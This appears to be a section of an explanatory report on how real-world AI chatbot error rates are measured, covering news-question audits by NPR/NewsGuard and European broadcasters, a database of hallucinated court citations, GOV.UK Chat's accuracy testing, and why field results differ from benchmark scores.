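No institute, including CAISI, UK AISI and the Singapore institute, appears to have announced regular access to developers' usage data or confidential incident reports. CAISI relied on workshops and papers for its monitoring report. UK AISI's 2025 research agenda lists usage data among the evidence the institute intends to use, but doesn't show that it has the data. Institutes may have confidential arrangements, but outsiders can't check their results.

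Institutes can consult public incident databases. Rao and colleagues name three, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. An ordinary error, such as a wrong refund deadline, would probably never appear in these databases.

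### Audits of answers about the news

Outsiders can still test a released product by asking it questions and checking the replies. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions in English based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines, and NPR assessed the results using NewsGuard's fact-checks.

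On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. Some of the remaining replies challenged the story without fully debunking it. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot as failing only if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine as failing if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. By these definitions, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The definition for search engines is generous, since a page passes with one accurate link that the user may never open.

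Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use, and that many "failed" replies gave useful context and links. The first objection is a good reason not to treat a quarter as the everyday error rate, but it matters less for the comparison because the chatbots and search engines were tested on the same questions. The sample is also small. If a chatbot debunks 75% of 30 stories, the margin of error is about ±15 points, and Microsoft Bing produced summaries for fewer than half the questions.

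Repeating this audit with the same questions could also give misleadingly good results. Google has updated some of the replies, and the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary. The companies may have fixed only the responses to those queries, so a fair repeat would need new questions.

In the largest audit, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The organizers chose 30 questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", favouring those that most broadcasters had covered and not considering difficulty. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible, and temporarily lifted any blocks that kept them from reading it.

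In total, 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 replies to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, opinion presented as fact, added editorial comment and missing context. A problem was "significant" if it had a material effect, such as an inaccuracy that could mislead the reader. The error rate depends heavily on which problems count:

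| What counts as an error | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Any problem, even a minor one | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Any factual inaccuracy, even a minor one | 48% |
| Significant inaccuracy in facts or quotations | 20% |
| Significant factual inaccuracy, leaving out quotations | 17% |

The 48% and 17% figures come from adding up the ratings for each assistant in the appendix. The widely reported 45% therefore mostly reflects problems other than false statements. Sourcing was the largest cause. Significant sourcing problems, including the lack of a direct source, appeared in 31% of replies, and Gemini gave more than half of those replies. Gemini had the worst overall result, with significant problems of any kind in 76% of its replies, but the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracy, at 14%.

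The subject of the question also made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Some errors came from old information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in a reply to at least one broadcaster. Copilot did so in a reply that also gave the date of his death.

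The broadcasters want AI companies to give them more control over their content and more prominent links, so they had an interest in the result. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one assistant, but not from judging all of them too strictly. The broadcasters checked every significant problem that a journalist had recorded, which catches false alarms better than missed errors. The audit didn't apply the same criteria to journalists' own articles, so it doesn't show how often those would fail.

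The EBU and BBC also compared the BBC's results with those from its December 2024 test. The share of replies with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 replies to 37% of 237, which is more than chance would explain. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The tests also differed in ways that affect the comparison, since three of the four assistants in the earlier test were paid versions and the later questions were less likely to concern fast-moving stories.

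The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It appears not to have published a repeat, and it was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026). A Polish organization that researches newspaper and magazine readership repeated the study in Polish, and *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports results similar to those in other countries.

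### Invented citations in court filings

Some court filings contain AI errors that users failed to catch. Lawyers and people representing themselves sometimes cite cases that an AI system made up. The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. He includes a case if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He normally excludes cases with only allegations, but makes a few exceptions at his discretion.

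The database had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a company that had downloaded the data, reported that the database listed 2,184 decisions by 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The total had tripled, growing by about five cases a day.

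In one case, decided in January, Judge Linda Kevins of the New York State Supreme Court objected that made-up citations waste the time and money of the court and the other side. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that she was also concerned for the reputation of judges whose names are attached to invented opinions.

Each entry is strong evidence that a failure occurred, because a judge has considered it. But the total is not an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. The 2,184 cases would be about 2% of 100,000 such filings, but only about 0.02% of 10 million. The count also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed or that a judge didn't mention. It could triple even if AI systems were making fewer mistakes, because more lawyers use AI, opponents check citations more carefully, or more people report cases to the database.

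Researchers can measure hallucination rates by putting questions to the software directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools that use RAG. These rates are per question, and a careful lawyer would remove many of the errors before filing anything. No institute appears to keep its own count, although the Canadian institute's research programme includes synthetic content in courts.

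### Checks on a government chatbot

GOV.UK Chat uses guidance on the government's website to answer questions about British public services. The Government Digital Service (GDS) added it to the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 so that staff could watch how people used it, and announced the launch in May, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, so a partial answer often fails. The remaining 10% therefore includes incomplete answers as well as false ones, and the share of false answers is probably below 10%.

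GDS published the 90% figure ten days before the quiet release, so it is a test score, not a measurement of the service in use. It also comes from the organization that built the chatbot. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, ran an independent check in May 2026. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* says the testers asked common tax questions on a range of topics and found some results encouraging and others limited. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), they concluded that the chatbot was useful for pointing people to guidance but that its accuracy might still be limited. This doesn't contradict the 90% figure, which is an average over all topics, because tax may be harder than most.

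Users' satisfaction barely changed while the accuracy score rose. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of users in the first trial found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. GDS judged those answers not accurate enough for a government site and noticed a few hallucinations. In the 2026 survey, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The two groups of users may have differed, but these figures provide no evidence that more accurate answers satisfy users more.

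The Open Data Institute compared answers about public services from models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with official sources. Computer Weekly reported in *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* that many answers were correct but quality varied widely, especially on specialized subjects.

### Why field results differ from test scores

OpenAI's AI grader found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses, while the broadcasters' journalists found a significant factual inaccuracy in 20% of ChatGPT's. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because the broadcasters tested an older model, GPT-4o, on news questions and used human graders. Error rates in use can also be lower than in tests. Claude Mythos Preview got about 27% of Anthropic's hardest factual questions wrong, but most users don't ask questions chosen for their difficulty.

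Poor audit results don't always come from testing an older or free model. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They’re all bad at citing news* tested whether chatbots could cite news articles and found that the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones.

Changing facts can raise or lower test scores. Under an answer key written in March 2025, a system that named Francis as the current pope would still earn a point in June, after his death. The broadcasters' journalists instead marked answers against the facts on the day of the reply. A fixed test can therefore miss errors that users would notice.

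A chatbot's accuracy in use can differ from its test score because the mix of questions changes, even if it handles each type of question as well as before. Suppose the shop tests its chatbot on 160 routine questions and 40 awkward ones, and it gets 98% of the routine ones and 80% of the awkward ones right. Its score is 94%. After Christmas, half the questions are awkward ones about gifts, so the shop should expect 89%. If staff then grade a random sample of 200 live replies and find only 82% correct, the change in questions explains about five points of the 12-point drop. The other seven probably have another cause, such as an outdated policy page or customers who word their questions differently from the test.

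The shop can calculate this because it has its customers' questions. Auditors of ChatGPT or Gemini would need to know how often people ask about topics such as trade wars, football or tax before they could turn their results into an error rate for everyday use, and only the developers have that information.
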